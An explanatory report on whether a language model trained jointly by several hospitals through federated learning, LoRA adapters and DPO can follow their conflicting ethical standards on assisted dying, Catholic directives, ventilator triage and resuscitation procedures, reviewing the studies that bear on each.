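# Can one medical language model, trained jointly by several hospitals, follow their conflicting ethical standards?

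## How hospitals train one language model together

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. Each organisation sends only its changes to the model to a server, which combines them. This is useful to hospitals because a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, from patterns in its training data) needs more clinical text than most single hospitals have, and privacy law restricts pooling patient records. *Integration of large language models and federated learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, opens with the example of three hospitals that want a medical model but individually lack enough data and cannot simply hand their records to each other.

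Hospitals also disagree about what care they should provide. Suppose that two hospitals share one model in a place where assisted dying is legal. Hospital A offers it to patients who meet the legal criteria, while Hospital B forbids it on its premises. An inpatient who meets the criteria asks the bedside assistant, "What are my options here?" At A, a good answer explains how to request an assessment. Either hospital's answer would mislead a patient at the other. But the model receives the same question at both hospitals and uses the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

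Can one model follow both standards, and should it? The same question arises over reproductive and gender care, resuscitation and the rationing of scarce treatment. No published study appears to have trained a language model across real hospitals with conflicting ethical standards and then checked its answers against each hospital's standards. The evidence comes from studies of separate parts of the problem, of which joint training is the best developed.

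### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). With hospitals in place of phones, one round works as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to the participating hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for one or more passes through the data.
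3. Each hospital returns its changed parameters to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The average is a weighted one. If hospital $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples, all $K$ hospitals together trained on $n$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that hospital $k$ returns in round $t$, then the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

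Suppose hospital A has 9,000 examples, hospital B has 1,000, and one of the model's parameters starts the round at 0.50. Training at A raises it to 0.60, and training at B lowers it to 0.20. The server weights each result by the hospital's share of the examples, which gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. The parameter rises overall, even though training at B lowered it by three times as much as training at A raised it.

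There is a good statistical reason for these weights. If every hospital took just one training step on all of its data, the weighted average of those steps would equal the step a single computer would take on the pooled records, because each example would count once. In practice, hospitals take many steps between rounds because communication is the slow part. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 this way, but the match with pooled training is then only approximate. The weights were chosen for efficient estimation, but when the examples contain ethical judgements, they also give hospitals with more records more influence over which judgements the model learns.

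Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not always produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this second result by having every hospital start each round from the same shared model.

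### Adapters

Sending a whole language model back and forth requires transferring a lot of data. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-billion-parameter model to clinical notes. One full copy of that model comes to about 30 gigabytes per hospital per round.

The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

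$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

Here $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but is built from far fewer numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a "rank" of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16,000 numbers, while $W_0$ holds a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. LoRA is based on the assumption that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to it. Tests by Hu and colleagues supported this assumption, with LoRA matching or beating full retraining on several models. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

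With this method, a hospital needs one good graphics card rather than a data centre. Li and colleagues trained their model within about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, and each site sent only its adapter. They report a 98.5% saving in communication, but the parameter counts in their results (41.9 million sent, out of 8.03 billion) give 99.48%. An adapter is also easy to detach and swap, so a hospital could keep one private, which makes adapters a natural place to store local values.

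Averaging adapters has a small complication, which is that the shared adapter can lose a change even where the hospitals agree on it. Li and colleagues average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one hospital has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ while another has $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both adapters make the same change, +1, but the separate averages are zero, so the shared adapter makes no change. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), a report on federated training with medical examination questions, describes the alternative, in which the server multiplies out each hospital's adapter before averaging.

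### Training on preferences

Federated averaging works the same way whatever the hospitals train on. The simplest option is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate reference answers. Developers more often instil values with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question in which the better one is marked. In the assisted-dying case, A would mark the answer that explains the assessment as better than the one that declines. B could mark the same two answers the other way round.

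There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their own method. Developers first train a separate reward model, which gives a score $r(x, y)$ to answer $y$ for question $x$. The scores should predict people's choices according to

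$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a large gap means near certainty. The language model then writes answers, receives scores for them, and shifts towards answers that score well. A penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. In a federation the server also needs a rule for combining the rewards of different hospitals.

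Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward, they could write down the language model that would be optimal under the penalty. Turning that equation around expresses the reward in terms of the language model itself: apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a question, the reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The common term cancels when one compares two answers. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. Let $g(y)$ be the gain of answer $y$, the logarithm of how much more likely it has become:

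$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. The loss falls as the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, grows faster than the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly influence each training step the most.

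Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, combined DPO with federated averaging and adapters under the name "federated value alignment". They preferred DPO to reinforcement learning because it has one stage instead of two and is more stable, which matters when a failed run means restarting every participant. In their worked example, the preferred answer is a refusal to explain how to make a bomb, a value that hardly anyone disputes. They listed differing preferences among participants as an open challenge.

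DPO helps on clinical tasks, at least with small models. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning alone on two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama 3's accuracy on open-ended medical board questions from 7% to 28%, and adding DPO afterward raised it to 36%. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough for a simple rule that distinguishes urinary tract infection from white cells in the urine without symptoms. DPO took two to four times as much computing.

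One of their tasks shows how preference data can reflect a local standard even when no one describes it as ethical. The model had to sort patient messages from Stanford clinics by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. One physician labelled all the messages using written criteria, and the team left out ambiguous ones. DPO raised Llama 3's F1 score for choosing who should reply from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But who should reply depends partly on staffing and on how much risk a clinic accepts. A clinic with other criteria would have labelled some of the same messages differently, and a model that reached the same score on those labels would have learned a different standard.

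### The medical evidence so far

Li and colleagues ran the most relevant test of federated language models in medicine. Their method, Fed-MedLoRA, applies federated averaging to adapters. A variant, Fed-MedLoRA+, also adjusts each site's weight based on how well its update performs on a few notes held by the server.

The work covers five sets of clinical notes, with 42,198 labelled entities and 41,570 relations between them. Three sets served as training sites: intensive-care notes from the MIMIC-III database, sample reports from the MTSamples collection, and notes from UT Physicians in Texas. Notes from two Boston hospital groups served as an outside test, and the team labelled 291 sentences from Yale New Haven Health to represent a hospital that joins late with little data. The model had to mark every medical problem, treatment, test and drug in a note and link these to details such as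 a dose or a body part.

The table gives F1 scores for the two-site experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of the model's marks that are correct with the share of true items it finds. Here, a mark counted as correct only if its boundaries were exact.

| Training | Entities, MIMIC-III | Entities, MTSamples | Relations, MIMIC-III | Relations, MTSamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.437 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
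| One site only | 0.803 | 0.843 | 0.648 | 0.721 |
| Fed-MedLoRA+ | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.826 |
| All data pooled | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.831 |

Federated training scored within a point of training on pooled data, which is the result that matters most to hospitals that cannot pool theirs. It also beat Bio_ClinicalBERT, an older, smaller language model specialised for clinical notes, which scored 0.753 on MIMIC-III entities after training at one site. The model from the three-site experiment scored 0.730 on the Yale notes without having trained on any of them, compared with 0.397 for the same model with no clinical training.

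Some of the gains are probably overstated. The "one site only" row averages models trained at each site, so its score on MIMIC-III mixes a model trained on MIMIC-III with one trained elsewhere. A hospital that trains on its own notes and uses the model at home would probably gain less from joining than the table suggests. The strongest general model compared, GPT-4o with no extra training, is more than two years old. The "sites" were existing datasets on the researchers' own systems, with two rounds of averaging, so the experiment did not involve hospitals running a federation day to day. Adding a third site lowered the federated entity score on MIMIC-III from 0.850 to 0.803. The score for pooled training fell there too, and Li and colleagues suspect that differences between the sites' notes and noise in the labels are the cause.

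The larger limit is that the task doesn't involve conflicting standards. Whether a note mentions a drug, and at what dose, has the same answer in every hospital, so each site adds evidence about the same target. High scores therefore show that hospitals can pool what they know, but give almost no evidence about whether a patient who asks about assisted dying would get hospital A's answer at A and hospital B's answer at B.

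### Differences in data and differences in values

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, describes several ways in which participants' data can differ. In one, the inputs $x$ differ between participants, but the relation from input to correct output $y$, $P(y \mid x)$, is the same for all. For example, one hospital may see older patients, or its doctors may use different shorthand, but the correct reading of a given note does not depend on where it was written. A single shared model is then a reasonable goal. In another, the same input has different correct outputs for different participants, and the survey concludes that some form of personalisation may be essential.

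In the medical literature, "heterogeneity" mostly means differences in data, and more training tends to help with these. *Flow of Knowledge* used medical exam questions from China, the United States and India, in two languages and several formats. After one round, the averaged model could do worse than the best model trained on a single country's questions. Later rounds closed the gap, and with the smallest model tested, the averaged model finished slightly ahead in average accuracy, at 53.6% against 52.4%. The gain is small and the project also promotes a blockchain token, so the result deserves little weight on its own. Still, the pattern makes sense because the three sets of examiners mostly agree on medicine, so training at each site moves the model towards roughly the same answers.

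Training has a different effect on the assisted-dying question, as the DPO loss shows. Suppose that A contributes nine preference pairs on this question for every one from B, that the two hospitals prefer opposite answers, and that nothing in the question reveals which hospital is asking. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "A's answer is better", matching the share of pairs that favour it. At that point, training has multiplied the starting model's odds of giving A's answer over B's by $9^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that is a factor of 81. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lowest value that Savage and colleagues tried, it is about 3.5 billion. Unless the starting model very strongly favoured B's answer, patients at B would practically always read A's policy. Supervised fine-tuning on the same mixture would instead produce A's answer about nine times in ten at both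 hospitals.

If the two hospitals contribute equally, the factor is 1. The odds stay where the starting model had them, and the company that built that model has in effect settled the matter. In neither case does it help for both hospitals to collect ten times as many pairs, because the proportions stay the same. (The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the combined loss, which federated averaging only approximates.)

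Theory about the training process supports the same conclusion. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) explains that when preferences differ, federated DPO with a fixed step size has an error floor that neither more communication nor longer training removes. Most federated work on preferences still aims to train one model for everyone, but *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) points out that such a model may not satisfy all participants when their preferences differ.

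The two kinds of difference are harder to tell apart in real records than their definitions suggest. If one hospital attempts resuscitation less often than another, its patients may be frailer, its policy may be different, or both. Giving the model every relevant clinical detail would in principle separate these explanations, but notes rarely contain them all. Even when hospitals really do disagree about the same input, the disagreement may not be about ethics. Li and colleagues checked a sample of 200 errors by hand and found that nine were mistakes by the human annotators. The server can't distinguish a mislabelled drug from a considered refusal to offer assisted dying, because both appear as an update that fits poorly with those from the other hospitals.

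This makes the weighting method in Fed-MedLoRA+ risky outside the task it was built for. The server tested each site's update on five validation records and gave less weight to sites whose updates did badly. That is sensible quality control for finding drug names. But if the five records were ethical questions with reference answers, whoever wrote those answers would set the standard for every hospital, and a hospital that disagreed would lose influence in every round.

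## What a hospital's ethical standard is, and how standards conflict

To learn a hospital's standard, a model needs examples of good answers. The hospital could write them from its policies, or take them from clinical notes, which record what its staff do. It could also ask clinicians which of two answers they prefer, or ask lawyers what the law requires. People call all four of these the hospital's values. The four overlap, but a model trained on one could answer quite differently from a model trained on another.

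### Policy, practice, personal values and law

Written policy is the hospital's official position, and it is the easiest of these to turn into training examples because it is explicit. A hospital that forbids assisted dying, for example, can write a hundred questions about it and mark the right answer to each. But policies go out of date. *Increasing Access to End-of-Life and Ending-Life Care*, a review of the policies that hospitals in Washington State had posted online in 2023, found that more than a fifth had expired or had gone at least five years without review.

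Practice can differ between hospitals without anyone deciding that it should. Dzeng, Batten and colleagues conducted 113 interviews with clinicians and administrators at three hospitals in California and Washington, two of which treated dying patients less intensively than the third. According to *High intensity end of life care remains the default at hospitals*, a trade-press account, patients' preferences did not fully explain the difference, and the researchers pointed to hospital culture. Notes from the third hospital would contain more examples of treatment continuing until death, and a model trained on them would learn that pattern even if no policy called for it.

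Personal values vary within a single ward. *Perspectives on the DNR decision process* surveyed 205 nurses and physicians in blood and cancer care about do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders. A DNR order is an instruction not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. Respondents picked the three most important of eight considerations for such an order. Both professions most often chose survival and quality of life afterwards. But nurses chose patient autonomy more often than physicians did (41% against 17%), and physicians chose avoiding harm more often than nurses did (49% against 18%). The survey didn't test whether these priorities lead to different decisions about the same patient. If they do, a hospital's preference data would depend on which profession labelled it. In the Stanford message-sorting task, one physician supplied every label.

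Staff may also act on their own values even when a policy exists. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspective on Palliative Care in Intensive Care Settings*, intensive-care staff said that care varied widely with personal beliefs, despite DNR guidelines. One physician explained that "we must give everybody a chance".

Laws limit what all hospitals in a state or country may do, and they can change practice in ways that have little to do with a hospital's own convictions. Dzeng, Bein and Curtis (2022), in *The Role of Policy and Law in Shaping the Ethics and Quality*, give two American examples. A 2017 Texas law required hospitals to get consent from the patient or a surrogate (the person who decides for a patient who cannot) before entering a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, either in writing or verbally before two witnesses. In New York before 2010, two physicians could enter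 a DNR order if resuscitation was medically futile. The law that replaced this rule kept technically the same standard of futility but was harder to apply, and physicians at some hospitals came to feel obliged to attempt resuscitation that they thought would not help. The article is a commentary by critics of both laws, and it doesn't measure how often this happened. If the critics are right, though, records from those hospitals would contain resuscitation attempts made out of legal caution, and a model could not distinguish them from attempts that the physicians believed in.

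A hospital's ethical standard is the set of rules and priorities it uses to decide which care to offer, refuse or limit, and how. Written policy is the closest thing to a statement of that standard. Practice and personal values are evidence of how far the staff share it, and law restricts what it may contain. Two hospitals' standards can conflict over whether an act is allowed at all, the threshold for an act that both allow, who gets scarce care first, and what procedure to follow.

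### Forbidden acts

Standards conflict most clearly when one hospital offers something that another forbids entirely. In the United States, Catholic hospitals follow the *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services*, set by the national conference of Catholic bishops (USCCB). The seventh edition, approved on November 12, 2025, forbids abortion, direct sterilisation, fertilisation outside the body and any participation in euthanasia or assisted suicide. Catholic hospitals must adopt the directives as policy and require staff to follow them as a condition of employment. Patients may refuse treatment that would burden them more than it helps, and they make the final judgement about that. But a Catholic hospital will not honour an advance directive (a patient's instructions for future treatment) that goes against Catholic teaching.

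The Catholic Health Association's *Catholic Health Care in the United States* (2026) counts more than 600 Catholic hospitals, which on any day care for more than one in seven US patients. These hospitals follow one set of directives and make up roughly a tenth of the 6,100 hospitals counted in the American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026).

A standard can change on a particular date, as the new edition shows. *Changes in the Seventh Edition of the Ethical and Religious Directives* (Knoblach, 2025) compares the new edition with the 2018 text, directive by directive, and identifies gender medicine as the most substantial addition. Under the new edition, Catholic hospitals must not provide surgery or hormones that aim to give a body the sexual characteristics of the opposite sex, but they must use other appropriate means to relieve the suffering of patients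 with gender dysphoria. The bishops also added rules against freezing embryos and against helping patients who stop eating and drinking in order to die, and expanded the text on palliative care and on care during and after miscarriage.

The bishops' written policy on gender medicine probably changed more than the care did. The Associated Press' *U.S. bishops officially ban gender-affirming care at Catholic hospitals* (2025) reported that most Catholic institutions had not offered such care before the vote, and that each bishop can decide whether to make the directives law in his diocese. Clinical notes from before and after the November 2025 vote might therefore look much the same on this point.

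A directive about referral may be the most important addition for a model that talks to patients. If a patient asks for something that Catholic teaching forbids, staff may not refer the patient to someone who will provide it. But if the patient has independently chosen another doctor or hospital and asks for a transfer, staff should help arrange it safely. If hospital B in the assisted-dying example were Catholic, the model would break this rule by directing the patient to a willing physician, or by refusing to help with a transfer to a hospital the patient had already picked. The model would therefore need to know what the patient has requested as well as what the hospital forbids.

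Even detailed directives leave some questions open. Knoblach notes that the directives on gender medicine do not list the forbidden interventions, probably so that they can cover future ones, and that it is unclear what would count as "facilitating" a patient's decision to stop eating and drinking. Nathaniel Blanton Hibner, an ethicist at the Catholic Health Association, writes in *The Road to Revision* (Health Progress, 2026) that the directives are a moral compass and "not a rule book", which is hard to reconcile with the duty to adopt them as policy. Two Catholic hospitals could adopt the same directives in good faith and still judge the same answer differently.

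Hospitals that forbid the same act may also disagree about what should happen next. Assisted dying has been legal in Washington State since 2009. In *Increasing Access to End-of-Life and Ending-Life Care*, hospitals whose policies did not support it outnumbered those whose policies did by 1.75 to 1. Of the roughly 55 unsupportive hospitals, 21 required patients who wanted assisted dying to transfer elsewhere. Nine provided referrals, one prohibited them, and 19 let each clinician choose between making a referral and telling patients to find a participating clinician themselves. Religious ownership did not settle the matter either, since some hospitals had kept secular policies after joining a Christian network. A model told only that a hospital is Catholic, or that it does not offer assisted dying, could still give the wrong answer about referral. (Whether a hospital is entitled to refuse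 is a separate question.)

### Thresholds

Hospitals that allow the same act can disagree about when a patient qualifies for it. Belgium legalised euthanasia in 2002. *Policies to improve end-of-life decisions in Flemish hospitals* (D'Haene, Vander Stichele and colleagues, 2009) reports a 2007 survey of all 67 acute hospitals in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of the country. Of the 37 that replied, 36 had a written policy on euthanasia. Ten left the decision entirely to physicians. About a third allowed euthanasia under the conditions set by law, and another third added their own conditions, such as extra palliative care or approval of each case by an ethics committee.

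None of the hospitals reported a ban, although 22 of the 37 were Catholic. This contrasts with the American directives and is another reason not to infer a hospital's standard from its religious affiliation. Still, 30 hospitals did not reply, and those with bans may have been less willing to answer. The data are also nearly two decades old, so they show how hospitals under one law can differ, but not what Flemish hospitals do now.

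Suppose a patient meets the legal criteria for euthanasia but has not yet had palliative care. One hospital could proceed, while another would require palliative care before considering the request. A model that applied the looser rule everywhere would mislead patients at the stricter hospital, and applying the stricter rule everywhere would delay patients at the other. The model will also get borderline cases that the policy does not describe. In those cases, a condition meant to improve decisions would suggest a different answer from one meant to make euthanasia harder to obtain, but D'Haene and colleagues could not tell which hospitals had written their guidelines for which purpose.

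The survey also found that only 17% of the hospitals with written positions on euthanasia routinely gave them to patients or families, while 76% gave them to physicians. Most of the rest provided them to patients on request, and 30% did not provide them at all. A bedside assistant that answered accurately would tell patients about thresholds that many hospitals had not chosen to publicise.

The Catholic directives contain thresholds as well as bans. For example, they require hospitals in principle to provide tube feeding to permanently unconscious patients. Feeding becomes optional when it cannot reasonably be expected to prolong life or when it burdens the patient excessively. A hospital that regards tube feeding as a treatment like any other might stop it earlier than a Catholic hospital would, though both accept that it may sometimes be stopped.

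### Priorities in rationing

When a treatment is scarce, a hospital needs a rule for who gets it first. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US hospitals expected to run short of ventilators. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals* (2020) reports a survey of bioethics programme directors about the hospitals associated with them. Sixty-seven directors (92%) replied. Thirty-six of the hospitals had no ventilator policy yet, and seven had policies the directors could not share. The paper compares 26 different policies, three of which came from state health departments.

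Twenty-five of the 26 policies ranked patients at least partly by how much they would benefit. They agreed less on other criteria. Fourteen cited need, 13 cited age, 10 cited conserving resources, and nine included a lottery. Half required or recommended that the people treating the patients not make the triage decisions. The hospitals all had links to academic bioethics programmes, so other hospitals may have been even less prepared.

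Policies that use the same terms can still disagree. Twenty of the policies used a version of the same score, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) tested how much difference the rest of a triage rule makes. It applied two prominent guidelines that both use SOFA to 40,439 intensive-care admissions in 2014 and 2015, all of patients who had received a ventilator.

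The New York State guideline first excludes patients with conditions that cause death almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, then ranks the rest by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. The guideline by White and Lo excludes no one, but adds points for chronic illnesses to the points for organ failure. These illnesses include cancers with an expected survival of less than ten years, so the guideline gives some weight to how long patients would live after treatment.

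| Admissions ranked lowest | New York State | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,612 | 1,738 |
| Share of all admissions | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Average age | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 39% | 56% |

Of the 4,695 admissions that at least one guideline placed in the lowest group, only 655 (14%) were in the lowest group under both. Every patient had in fact received a ventilator, so the researchers could see how patients in each guideline's lowest group fared. More than half of those in White and Lo's lowest group survived.

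High overall accuracy is also weak evidence that a model follows a hospital's priorities. Suppose a hospital uses the White and Lo guideline but its model has learned New York's. On these numbers, the model would be right 90% of the time about whether an admission belongs in the lowest group, but it would miss 62% of the admissions that the hospital would put there and wrongly put 2,957 others in that group. The two rules agree about most patients because most are in no danger of losing a ventilator under either.

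Turning such a policy into training examples also requires choices that the policy leaves open. The published New York guideline assigned patients with a SOFA score of exactly 7 to no group, so Wunsch and colleagues put them in the highest. Using each patient's worst measurements from the first day instead of the earliest ones raised the share of patients in the guideline's lowest group from 8.9% to 11.3%. The policy itself can also change, as White and Lo's guideline did in April 2020 after critics argued that it violated antidiscrimination law.

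A hospital with no policy contributes no examples of its own, so a shared model would probably give it a rule learned from the other hospitals. In spring 2020, more than half of the surveyed hospitals had no policy.

### Procedures

Two hospitals can agree on which care is right but disagree on who must approve it or how long the approval lasts. For *Variation in local trust Do Not Attempt Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (DNACPR) policies*, Freeman, Field and Perkins (2015) sent freedom-of-information requests for resuscitation policies to 48 English National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, community services and ambulances, and all 48 responded. The trusts worked under the same law and national guidance, and every hospital and community policy accepted the same grounds for deciding against resuscitation: that it would be futile, that it would bring no overall benefit,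 or that the patient refused it.

Procedures varied much more. Seven trusts let senior nurses make the initial decision, and 15 let specialist trainee doctors do so. Only 8% of trusts required staff to discuss the decision with the wider clinical team, while 74% recommended it. At 54% of the acute hospital trusts, a decision remained valid indefinitely, but at 31% it lapsed when the patient went home. Decisions from 13 of the 26 acute trusts were fully portable to other organisations. One ambulance service required the original form as proof, while two would accept a verbal decision.

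Suppose a patient goes home with a decision against resuscitation, returns a month later, and has a cardiac arrest. A nurse asks the model whether the decision still applies. Under some of these policies it does, and under others the staff should attempt resuscitation unless a doctor has made a new decision. Two hospitals with different policies may agree on when resuscitation is worthwhile, yet no single answer is acceptable at both. Other procedural differences are easier to accommodate. A model that always asked for a second doctor's agreement would satisfy a hospital that requires it, though it would cause some delay at one that doesn't.

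Not every such difference reflects a moral position. The national guidance did not specify how long decisions should last, and Freeman and colleagues attribute some of the variation to its loose wording and some to legitimate local needs. They also found policies that failed to follow clear recommendations. There is little reason to preserve a hospital's rule in a model if the rule exists only because nobody revised it, but the training examples would look the same as if the hospital had chosen the rule deliberately.

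The kinds of conflict can also overlap. *The wide variability in ethics consult mandates* lists posthumous sperm donation among the situations in which some US hospitals require an ethics consultation. The Catholic directives prohibit taking sperm or eggs from a patient who has died. One hospital may therefore require a consultation about a procedure that another has already ruled out.

### What clinicians know of their own policies

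These comparisons all concern hospitals' written policies. Piscitello, Lopez Wolwowicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw*, examined whether clinicians know and use such policies. Between July and October 2024, they interviewed 10 nurses and 8 senior physicians from intensive care units in three academic hospital systems in the US Northeast, South and West. Each system had a policy on withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment that was available to all its clinicians.

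The interviewer asked what participants knew about these policies and then how clinicians at their hospital would handle three cases:

- A surrogate requests treatment that the physician considers inappropriate.
- A surrogate requests treatment that cannot work physiologically.
- A patient with a severe brain injury is on life support and has no one to speak for them.

The researchers compared the responses with the hospital's policy, state law and the recommendations of medical societies.

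All 18 clinicians described gaps in their knowledge of the policies. A physician with ten years at the same hospital said that if such policies existed, it was "news to me". Others knew there were policies but not what was in them, or could not find them on the hospital's website. One nurse described six-hour stretches when nobody could work out which policy applied. When asked what influences decisions about life support, participants mentioned futility, quality of life, and the wishes of patients and families. None mentioned hospital policy until the interviewer did, and they then disagreed about whether their colleagues followed it.

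No participant's account of the three cases included every step that the hospital's policy or state law required. Most importantly, nobody mentioned offering to transfer the patient to another institution. State law in all three places, and policy at two of the systems, required clinicians to make this offer when a patient or surrogate disagrees with a refusal of life-sustaining treatment. In the case of inappropriate treatment, nobody mentioned review by a hospital committee or an appeal, though medical societies recommend both.

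Piscitello and colleagues conclude that hospital policies may have little influence on these decisions. The interviews support that only in part, and are stronger evidence that staff barely know the policies. Eighteen people at teaching hospitals described what they and their colleagues do, but the researchers did not observe them at work. A clinician who forgets to mention transfer in an interview might still offer it at the bedside. Policies can also influence decisions through people the study did not interview, such as the ethicists and lawyers whom clinicians call when a case becomes difficult.

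The case of futile resuscitation shows how much a model's answer could depend on where its training examples come from. The entries below follow from the participants' reports and their hospitals' rules.

| Source of the examples | What a model might learn to do when a surrogate requests futile resuscitation |
|---|---|
| Written policy | At two of the three systems, offer a transfer if the surrogate disputes a refusal |
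| State law | At all three systems, offer a transfer if the surrogate disputes a refusal |
| Reported practice | Refuse, make a brief attempt or resuscitate fully, with no mention of transfer |
| Clinicians' personal values | Refuse to prolong suffering, or make a brief attempt to spare the family guilt |

A model trained on clinical notes would therefore tend to learn the practice that staff write down, including practice that breaks the hospital's own rules. Some physicians in the study said they could not enter a DNR order against a surrogate's wishes, so they recorded that resuscitation would not help, and when the patient's heart stopped they went into the room and told the team to stop. In such cases the formal order still calls for full resuscitation, so a model trained on the orders would learn the opposite of what the physicians intend. A model trained on the full notes would have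 to reconcile the orders with what the physicians wrote.

A model trained on notes could also learn patterns that no hospital would endorse. Most of the clinicians worried that decisions about life support differ by patients' age, race or language. One physician recalled two equally sick patients, one White and one Black, who both needed a new heart valve to survive an infection. The team offered surgery to the White patient and hardly raised it with the Black patient. None of the participants thought their policies addressed such disparities. If the records include these decisions, the model is trained to imitate them.

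Training a model on policy avoids copying those decisions directly, but the model may then follow rules that staff do not. On transfer, this would be an improvement, because the family would hear about an option they are entitled to. It could be harmful where the policy is obsolete or where, as one nurse complained, policies contradict each other. Clinicians might also reject correct answers because they don't recognise the rule behind them. If the hospital then trained the model on those clinicians' ratings, it could move back towards existing practice.

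A hospital therefore has to choose which of these the model should follow before it can measure a compliance rate. Policy seems the better starting point, at least for duties to patients such as the offer of a transfer, because the hospital has formally committed to them and can correct the text when it is wrong. Clinical notes are still useful for finding rules that staff ignore or cannot apply. Someone with authority at the hospital then has to decide, case by case, whether to change the policy or the practice.

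## What it means for a model to reflect a standard

Once a hospital has chosen rules for its model, it needs a way to check whether the model follows them. This is hard because a model can state a rule correctly, give good arguments for it, and still recommend something that breaks the rule.

### Describing, discussing and deciding

Canada, where assisted dying is legal, has real counterparts to hospitals A and B. Northern Health, a public health authority in British Columbia, has a policy of informing patients about assisted dying and fulfilling their requests where appropriate. St. Boniface Hospital's *Responding to Inquiries and Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD)* (2025) requires patients at the Winnipeg hospital to transfer elsewhere for an assisted death. Staff must also tell them that they cannot have one if they are too ill or frail to move, or if they decline the transfer.

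A model can describe both policies without contradicting itself, because one hospital provides assisted dying and the other transfers patients who want it, no matter where someone asks. The model can also explain that supporters appeal to patients' right to control how they die, and that opponents believe a doctor should never intentionally end a life. A fair account of that debate would be much the same at both hospitals.

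The conflict starts when the model has to decide something. A patient might ask the bedside assistant, "What are my options here?", or ask it to start a request, or a nurse might ask it what to do next. If the assistant offers to arrange an assisted death on the ward, it follows one hospital's policy and breaks the other's. To decide by a standard is to follow it when recommending, acting or telling a patient what will happen.

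Describing an option can amount to helping a patient pursue it. For example, giving a patient the name of a physician willing to provide assisted dying could break the Catholic directive on referral. *Medical Assistance in Dying*, the standard that British Columbia's medical regulator (CPSBC) sets for physicians, allows them to decline to assess patients for assisted dying or to perform it, and does not require a formal referral. But physicians must give patients enough information and assistance to make an informed choice, so saying nothing can break the standard. Providence Health Care (2022), a Catholic organisation in Vancouver, has a policy that reflects Catholic teaching and also sets out steps for a safe and timely transfer. A model used there would have to explain assisted dying without helping to provide it on site.

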